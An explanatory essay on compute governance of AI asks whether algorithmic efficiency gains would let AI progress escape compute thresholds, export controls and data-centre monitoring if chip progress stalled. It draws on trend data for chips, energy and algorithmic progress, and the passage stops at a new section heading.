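# If hardware progress stalls, does algorithmic progress escape governance?

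## Compute governance and the argument that algorithms escape it

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips that developers need to build and run it. Governments have restricted who may buy the most advanced chips and have attached legal duties to models whose training takes more than a set amount of calculation. Since about 2010, the most capable general models have tended to be the ones that took the most calculation to train, and compute governance relies on this pattern. Its critics, and some of its supporters, worry about what happens if the pattern weakens. One version of the worry is that if chips stopped improving, developers might put their effort into better algorithms instead, which governments cannot count or withhold as they can chips.

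### What compute is, and how much of it a model takes

Compute is the calculating work that chips do. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with the amount of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

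A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they make the model useful by training it further on worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and reinforces whatever scores well. Running the finished model is called inference.

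As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, with 2 used to pass the token through the model and 4 to learn from it. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token. It was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Multiplying 6 by 49 billion by 33 trillion gives about 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at its peak. At 30% of that speed, a common working assumption, one chip would need about a thousand years, and ten thousand chips would need between five and six weeks. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, is Grok 4's, which took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, roughly fifty times as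 much.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token for inference, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly one hundred-billionth of the compute that went into pretraining. But inference across all answers adds up to a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025.

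Post-training compute is harder to estimate because its share has been changing. For years, post-training took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates, very roughly, that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In experiments on very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that performance was best when reinforcement learning used about 20% of total compute at 50 million parameters and about 28% at 680 million. These shares are far above 1%, but they may not carry over to models the size of DeepSeek's, which are thousands of times larger.

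### Why regulators chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost. Compute comes from physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this gives it four properties that make it easier to govern.

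Outsiders can detect large compute clusters. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in a building that needs permits and a grid connection. Epoch AI tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permit records, and its *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that puts the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre. But a regulator generally needs the operator's cooperation to learn what the chips are doing.

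Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users cannot use the same second of its time. Published algorithms lack these properties. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Much of the argument that algorithms escape governance rests on this difference.

Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, and a developer can work out the cost of a training run before starting it, as in the DeepSeek calculation above. Skill and ingenuity can't be measured this way. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. In 2024 one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Ownership is also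 fairly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

These properties make compute easy to govern, but it is worth governing only if it also tracks what models can do. The link comes from scaling laws, which are fitted curves showing that a model's prediction error falls steadily as training compute rises. Capability at particular tasks improves less smoothly, so *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats a large training run as a reason to look more closely at a model, not as a measure of danger in itself.

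*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that policymakers have come to treat compute, a practical bottleneck for frontier research, as a proxy for the risk that someone will turn AI into a weapon, partly because compute suits existing export controls. The objection has force for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro took. The objection has less force for general-purpose models, which most compute rules were written for.

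Those rules rely on four main instruments:

- **Compute thresholds** attach duties to models above a given amount of training compute. A US executive order introduced the first in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025; the European Union's AI Act contains another.
- **Export controls** deny advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to particular countries. The United States imposed such controls on China in October 2022 and extended them a year later.
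- **Chip tracking** would record where each advanced chip is and who holds it, for instance in an international registry.
- **Data centre monitoring** covers identity checks on cloud customers, billing records, electricity use and software that recognises AI training from a cluster's behaviour.

The four are at very different stages of readiness. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility and counts cloud billing records as usable today. Software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators trying to disguise their work. Meters built into chips, which would count FLOP directly, still lack a working prototype. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, none of the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check the compute figures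 that developers report.

### The argument in five steps

Sastry and colleagues pointed out the weakness in their own proposal. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so training to that level becomes "somewhat less governable" each year. They added that extra scrutiny of large training runs could encourage research into more efficient methods, although the commercial reasons for such research were already very strong.

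Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest recent statement of the problem in *The Closing Window*. Barnett imagines an international agreement that bans training above a fixed amount of compute and gathers all large clusters into monitored data centres. The agreement works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and every model trained below the limit is harmless. Algorithmic progress erodes both conditions. States would have to keep lowering the limit, and if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, regulation through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett classes this kind of erosion as almost impossible to reverse.

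In both of these accounts, algorithms improve and thresholds weaken whether or not hardware stalls. A stall would, however, affect the standard reply, which Sastry and colleagues also give. The reply is that while matching last year's best model gets cheaper, building this year's gets more expensive, so the most capable systems stay with a few large developers whom a regulator can find. This assumes that the biggest training runs keep growing and that the extra compute keeps making models more capable. If the runs stopped growing, the gap between the cost of a frontier model and everyone else's budget would stop widening, and the reply would be much weaker.

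With the stall included, the argument runs as follows:

1. Hardware progress slows.
2. Developers move their effort into algorithms. These include distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and methods that get more out of a model at inference.
3. Algorithms keep improving even though compute no longer grows.
4. The resulting models need too little compute, or the wrong kind, to fall under compute rules.
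5. So AI progress escapes governance.

In step 4, "the wrong kind" means compute that a training threshold doesn't count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run and omit test runs and post-training. The EU's broader rule also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Neither approach counts the compute people use to run a finished model as training compute.

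The argument depends on step 3, but not on the shift of effort in step 2. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, the compute needed for a given capability would still drop; a shift would only speed this up. Step 5 is stronger than the earlier steps support, because a model that falls outside compute rules may still be subject to other rules.

Whether hardware is slowing depends on both the performance a dollar buys and the total compute developers can get, and one can stall while the other grows. Neither had stalled by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports performance per dollar rising 49% a year and the computing power of newly sold chips growing 2.5-fold a year, so step 1 is a hypothesis about the future. The best test of whether scarcity moves effort into algorithms is how developers already short of chips behave, especially Chinese companies under US export controls.

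The measured pace of past improvement isn't enough to show that algorithms can improve without growing compute. It also matters whether the gains appear in training runs of every size or only in very large ones, and how much compute researchers use to find them. Sastry and colleagues note that compute is arguably a significant driver of algorithmic progress, because it lets researchers test more designs and see effects that may appear only at scale. If that is right, a hardware stall would also slow algorithmic progress, and steps 1 and 3 would be in tension.

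Step 4 depends on what a regulator can still observe when developers use distillation, reinforcement learning or heavy inference. The conclusion then depends on how far governments could lower their thresholds and whether they could write workable rules for research itself or for a model's measurable capabilities.

### Three meanings of "escape"

People who say that progress will escape governance may have any of three situations in mind, and the remedies differ.

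Sometimes nobody detects the training. A company might buy smuggled chips, install them in a building that isn't on any register, and train a model there. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for investigators to follow. Algorithmic progress makes this easier because a model can be trained on fewer chips, and a smaller cluster is easier to hide.

In other cases the authorities can see the activity, but it falls below the legal threshold. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a project in the continual training of frontier models, reports its compute stage by stage, following the EU's method. The total for the larger model is 4.6×10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk, so the heavier duties do not apply on the basis of compute alone.

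The remaining possibility is that everyone knows about the activity, but too many people do it, or do it on too small a scale, to police. In 2023 researchers used one graphics chip and $200 to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model that anyone could download from Meta. A government could make that illegal, but it could not inspect everyone who owns a graphics chip.

Better tracking and inspection would help against hidden clusters. A government can cover training that falls under the trigger by lowering it, but every reduction brings in more developers, and if algorithms keep improving, the regulator ends up trying to supervise thousands of small ones. Sastry and colleagues instead recommend exempting small-scale computing altogether, largely to protect privacy and avoid concentrating power, and they accept that low-compute models will need other kinds of policy.

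## What it would mean for hardware progress to stall

A forecast that AI hardware will stall may mean that chips stop improving, that the world adds chips more slowly, that the largest training runs stop growing, or that governments cap compute. Any of these can happen without the others. They differ in how much compute developers still gain each year, and so in how much pressure developers are under to find better algorithms.

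### Four kinds of stall

Chips improve in price-performance (the computing speed a dollar of hardware buys) and in energy efficiency (computing speed per watt). Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. By this measure, price-performance has risen 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. If chip progress stalled, both growth rates would fall towards zero.

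Growth in the world's stock of chips can slow even while the chips keep improving, if factories cannot make enough of them, grids cannot power them or investors will not pay for them. The stock can also grow quickly while price-performance barely improves. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose only 6% a year, which on its own would have looked like a stall. But the computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 because buyers spent much more, with quarterly spending on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips rising from $1.8 billion at the start of the year to $13.4 billion at the end. Price-performance then about doubled each year as Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over sales, so a flat year between generations is weak evidence of a lasting halt.

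The compute used in the largest training run can depart from both trends, because developers choose how to divide their chips. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 while the company's total compute was growing about fourfold a year.

A government could also impose the stall. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) discusses capping the compute that laboratories use for research and development while they continue to deploy AI. Chips keep improving under such a cap. With performance per dollar rising 49% a year, the hardware for a training run of fixed size gets about a third cheaper annually, so more developers can afford to reach the cap or secretly exceed it. If chips stopped improving, the number of developers who could afford this would largely stop growing.

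### How the growth rates multiply

The compute in a training run is the money tied up in its chips, times the speed each dollar buys, times how long the chips run and how much of their peak speed they achieve. The yearly growth factors therefore multiply:

growth in training compute = growth in price-performance × growth in spending × growth in run length and utilisation

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval of Epoch AI's that runs from four to six. Price-performance has contributed a factor of 1.49. Epoch AI also finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 and by 1.4 leaves about 2.4 for spending on the chips in the run, along with any change in utilisation. (Epoch AI's figure for the growth in training costs is higher, at 3.5, apparently because it charges for time on the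 chips and so already includes run length. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed total.)

Freezing the chips removes only the 1.49:

| Case | Price-performance | Spending on chips in the run | Run length | Training compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 1.49 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 17 months |
| Chips stop improving | 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 23 months |
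| Chips stop improving and runs stop lengthening | 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 32 months |
| Nothing grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | never |

The trends cover different years, so the table is only approximate. The 3.4 uses the midpoint of the interval for price-performance, and the ends of the interval give 3.0 and 3.7. Across that range, most of the growth has come from developers buying more chips and running them for longer, which a halt in chip design would not directly stop.

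There is also a limit to how long a training run is worth making. A developer who wants a model ready by a certain date can start now with today's chips and methods, or wait for better ones and train for less time. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, and the developer can't upgrade either during the run. A run of length *T* that ends on that date then yields effective compute proportional to *T* × e^(−*gT*), which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's median estimates are that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year and that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, an older figure than the 1.49. These rates give a best length of 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own result. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

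If hardware stopped improving, developers would gain less by waiting. With only the threefold algorithmic gain left in the formula, the longest worthwhile run would rise to about 11 months, a one-time increase of about a quarter.

### Where the trends stood in late 2026

Epoch AI sees hints that the 2.5-fold yearly growth in newly sold computing power is slowing, but the hints are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin generation. Measuring sales in FLOP/s also misses some of the improvement in hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Inference depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic speed, so what users get could keep improving even if FLOP per dollar stalled.

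Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor on a single base held back chip production in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both, according to Epoch AI, but only about 12% of the advanced processor silicon. The packaging shortage has since eased. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projects that the shortfall at TSMC, the main supplier, would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

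Electricity may be the tighter limit. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on the November outlook of the International Energy Agency (IEA) and identifies power grids, not chips, as the bottleneck. The outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. It projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, a figure Kitson (2026) also reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is about double the 2025 level. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030 and considers faster near-term growth less likely because of bottlenecks.

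The IEA's central projection is hard to reconcile with recent growth in compute. It has electricity use tripling in five years, or growing about 25% a year. With 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, AI compute would grow about 1.7-fold annually, whereas the installed stock roughly tripled in 2025. The comparison is crude, because old chips stay in service and growth may be faster in the early years. Still, either compute growth slows considerably before 2030 or the projection is too low. If energy efficiency stopped improving, the projected electricity would support compute growth of only about 25% a year.

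Growth at individual data centres also depends on efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (3.3-fold a year), and the record for power has doubled every ten months (2.3-fold a year). Better efficiency accounts for the difference. If chips stopped improving, computing capacity at the largest site could grow only as fast as its power supply.

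Companies are still investing in the buildout, but their spending is growing faster than the cash that funds it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports a June 2026 finding that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep building at that pace.

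### When compute growth might slow

Analysts have expected a slowdown for years. When AlphaFold was still a recent success, a report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in computing power would slow and that better hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully make up the difference. But the compute used to train frontier models kept growing about fivefold a year.

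Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* attributes the predicted slowdown to the longer waits for larger amounts of compute. A laboratory can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns at each scale before paying for the next, so every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035. Training runs could keep growing at their old pace for another year or two if laboratories used a larger share of their chips for training.

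Spending has not followed that path so far. The forecast started from growth of about 2.2-fold a year in OpenAI's compute spending, but by November 2026 OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out, however, that the two companies have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together they used perhaps 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require more than doubling capital spending every year, from perhaps a trillion dollars.

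What would slower growth in compute do to AI itself? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work with the "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the forecasting model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor *A*. That factor grows according to

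d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

where *E* is experiment compute, the FLOP spent on trying out research ideas, and β and λ are positive constants. A positive β means that each further proportional improvement is harder to find. When *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of algorithms too, and with it the growth of the time horizon.

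Whitfill and colleagues then apply OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80% reliability is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the progress toward it has to happen during the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are nearly constant. Time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same line in both, and a single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but does not test the model's assumed link between experiment compute and algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a rapid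 takeoff driven by software alone. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption that algorithmic progress needs growing compute, and is not evidence for it.

### Frozen chips and a fixed stock

Suppose that chips stop improving from 2027, but factories keep making them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, so about 13 million of those were sold in 2025. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. If output then stayed at its 2026 level and no chips wore out, the stock would grow 62% in 2027, 38% in 2028 and 22% in 2030, when it would reach about 187 million, three and a half times its size when chips stopped improving.

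Factories could also expand. Only about 11% of leading-edge processor silicon went into the four big designers' AI chips in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and those designers could get more by outbidding phone and laptop makers. They would also need more packaging capacity. I-Connect007, a trade publication, cites a forecast that TSMC will expand its main packaging line by over 60% by 2027. Power would be harder to find, since doubling compute would take twice the electricity.

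In a much harsher case, the stock of chips is fixed because factories make only enough to replace those that fail. The leading developers could still enlarge their training runs for a while by buying out other users, moving chips from inference to training, and training for longer. Two companies that together held a fifth of the world's compute could increase their holdings at most fivefold, after which there would be none left to acquire.

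With frozen chips, researchers still have more compute for experiments every year, so continued algorithmic progress would not show that algorithms can improve without hardware growth. Testing that claim requires a fixed stock of hardware.

### What a stall would do to compute rules

Better algorithms and cheaper FLOP both make it cheaper to reach a given capability. A freeze in chip design would help a regulator in one respect, because it would nearly end the second trend. With FLOP per dollar growing 49% a year, the hardware for a run of fixed size costs about a seventh as much after five years. Prices could still fall during a freeze if chipmakers accepted lower margins. The H100 became about a fifth cheaper between 2023 and 2025, after inflation, without any change to the chip.

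A stall would also keep old chips in use for longer. Chips usually fall out of use because newer ones do the same work for less money and power. Spending on H100s and H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, once the newer Blackwell chips were widely available. Chips already installed hold their value better. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported in March that rental prices were still rising even for chips of the H100's generation, by then almost two generations old. Those prices show that age alone does not make a chip worthless. They don't show how long a chip would last in a stall, because they reflect a shortage at a time when chips were still improving.

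Enforcement would be harder if chips stayed useful for longer. Smuggled chips would remain competitive until they broke. Meters or location checks built into new chips would also take longer to reach the whole stock, because owners would have less reason to replace their old chips. How much this delay matters depends on how many new chips are made. In the frozen-chip example, chips sold before 2027 make up less than a third of the stock by the end of 2030, but they would still be most of it if the total stock stayed fixed.

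The other worry is that lagging chipmakers would catch up, so supply would no longer be concentrated among the few suppliers on which export controls depend. For example, a manufacturer whose chips offer a tenth of the leader's performance per dollar and improve by 49% a year stays tenfold behind while the leader improves at the same rate. If the leader stops improving, the manufacturer catches up in just under six years.

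Whether followers could keep up that rate is unknown, because the leading chips have not stopped improving for long enough to find out. The answer would also depend on what caused the stall. A physical limit on chip design would leave followers with a fixed target. A shortage of memory or electricity could slow them too, while a cap that applied only to the leading countries would give followers elsewhere time to catch up without slowing them. Matching the leader's chip design is easier than matching its volume of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The leader's stock would keep growing as long as factories kept running.

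The nearest thing to evidence that a shortage spreads production across more companies comes from chip packaging. As TSMC's packaging lines filled up, chip designers took orders to other firms such as SPIL and Amkor, and Intel's competing technology gained ground. Fabrication of advanced processors remained concentrated, with TSMC still holding about 90% of the market in 2025.

Even if followers did catch up in six years, algorithmic progress would be a faster problem for compute rules. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 500-fold over those six years.

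## How fast algorithms improve, and what the estimates measure

A threefold gain every year is a cautious assumption by recent standards. In 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates for pretraining and found error bars that ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The gains compound, so over six years a twofold yearly gain cuts the compute needed for a given capability 64-fold, while a tenfold yearly gain cuts it a million-fold. Some of the spread in the estimates comes from thin data, and the rest arises because researchers have used "algorithmic progress" to mean several different things.

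### Efficiency as a ratio of compute

Algorithmic progress means any change in methods or data that lets a developer reach a given capability with less compute. Researchers measure it as a compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

Both amounts refer to the same level of performance. If the old method needed 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some test score and the new one needs 2×10²⁴, the gain is 5. Multiplying the gain by the compute a developer really used gives effective compute, which is what the old method would have needed to do as well:

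effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

With a gain of 5, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP should match an old-style run of 5×10²⁵.

These formulas assume the gain is the same for runs of every size, but for some methods it grows with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a model design that saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. An estimate of progress therefore depends on the scale of the runs used to measure it.

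Many papers give a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the compute needed for a capability halves every *h* months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/*h*) in a year. A halving time of 8 months is therefore a yearly factor of about 2.8, 3 months is a factor of 16, and 2 months is a factor of 64.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, effective compute grows 15-fold a year; if they add a tenfold gain, it grows 50-fold. Scaling laws relate performance to the logarithm of compute, and on that scale algorithms supply 41% of the growth in the first case and 59% in the second. If physical compute stopped growing while algorithmic gains somehow continued unchanged, effective compute would therefore grow at 41% or 59% of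 its previous pace on that scale. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress matters for predicting both how much a stall would slow AI down and how quickly old thresholds would become outdated.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

Both common methods estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from existing models. For each model, researchers need an estimate of training compute, a measure of performance and a release date.

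One method fits a scaling law that has time in it. The standard example is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Slightly simplified, their equation is

*L* = *E* + *A* / (*N*e^(*pt*))^α + *B* / (*D*e^(*qt*))^β

Here *L* is the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *t* the time in years. *E* is a lower limit on the loss, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The equation is an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as the model and its training data grow, except that the two exponential terms make each parameter and each token count for a little more every year.

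A computer then finds the constants that best fit the observed losses, including the rates *p* and *q*. To reach the same loss *t* years later, a developer needs e^(*pt*) times fewer parameters and e^(*qt*) times fewer tokens. Training compute is about 6*ND*, so it falls by a factor of e^((*p*+*q*)*t*). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The threefold figure that many forecasts still use comes from this estimate, which covers only pretraining and mostly a period before chatbots.

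Newer models have usually also been bigger, so it is hard to tell from such data how much of an improvement came from size and how much from method. The split depends heavily on the assumed shape of the equation. These equations also tend to treat all developers in a given year as equally skilled, which they plainly aren't. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the forecast of AI time horizons under a compute slowdown, argued that this assumption could bias one such estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. A threefold yearly gain, for example, would shrink to 13% a year if its growth rate were cut to a ninth. The reviewer at Epoch AI, who had worked on the paper Whitfill criticised, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

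Whitfill and colleagues compared models within one family for their forecast, which avoids part of the difficulty because the slope is then close to the effect of compute alone. Any difference between an old family and a new one that the slope doesn't explain may be algorithmic progress. Epoch AI makes a similar rough calculation with OpenAI's models. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects. Judging by how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models, the difference amounts to a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

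The other common method assumes much less about how compute and performance are related. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied it to models from 2023 to 2025:

1. Choose a level of capability, such as a certain score on an index of benchmarks.
2. Go through the models that reach it in order of release, keeping each one that needed less training compute than any before it.
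3. Plot the compute of these record holders on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and draw the best-fitting line. The slope is the yearly fall in compute for that level.
4. Repeat for other levels and combine the slopes.

Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and a capability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The median slope was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by Scher's own judgement of which capability levels mattered most was about 60-fold, which means the compute needed halved every two months. For the following year, Scher expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

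Some of the difference from the 2024 figure is real, because Scher studied later years and included gains from post-training. But each line is fitted to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that individual lines of this sort can be as steep as 30,000-fold a year.

Estimates that track the record for the least compute used to reach a given performance also tend to overstate how much the typical model has improved. Models vary widely in how much performance they get from their compute, so an unusually efficient one becomes more likely as developers release more models. The record would therefore keep falling for a while even if the typical model got no more efficient. A small model that learned from a larger one also appears to need very little compute, because its total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. The record may still be the right measure for a regulator, because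 a compute threshold misses a dangerous capability as soon as one developer can reach it with less compute, even if the typical developer cannot.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The best guess of Epoch AI's reviewer is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This counts all training compute, including post-training. Even at the low end, the compute needed would halve every year. The reviewer relies more on several kinds of evidence pointing to large gains than on any single estimate, and expects to keep revising the guess.

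Of the data needed to estimate algorithmic progress, training compute figures are the scarcest. Leading developers rarely publish them, so outsiders estimate compute from hardware, run length or model size. Performance is also hard to track for long, because models soon score close to the maximum on any given benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting many benchmarks on a common scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same one. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones, but broadly consistent with them.

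Estimates of algorithmic progress still depend on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures began rising two to three times as fast around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. An estimate based on the first three measures would therefore show faster algorithmic progress than one based on the fourth. If developers have trained specifically for popular benchmarks, estimates based on those benchmarks overstate general progress.

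Prices are another possible measure of algorithmic progress. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gathered current and historical prices for running benchmarks, because many of the best scores have come from models that cost more to use. Prices are easier to observe than training compute, but they reflect the cost of using a model rather than training it, and they also change with chip costs and profit margins.

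Most estimates largely miss gains from post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect across 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to its pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress in these models happened without pretraining loss improving, and an estimate based on loss alone would miss it.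 That half can't all be credited to better methods, because developers were also using more compute for reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer.

Better data is the last complication, and perhaps the most important. Epoch AI checks the estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain each year by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, but the differences in design don't obviously explain so large a gain. The reviewer thinks the rest came partly from cleaner and synthetic training text, and partly from a few methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

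Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the contribution of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on many combinations of the two, such as an old recipe with new text, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains hardly depended on each other, so they can be multiplied to give a combined gain of 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

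That is low compared with the other estimates, which may be because the runs were tiny. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a million times as much compute. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb mediocre text, and that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't detect these effects. Extrapolating the trend is also risky if data has been the main driver. Developers can filter a fixed stock of human writing only so far, so continued progress would then depend on how well synthetic text can replace human writing.

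### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

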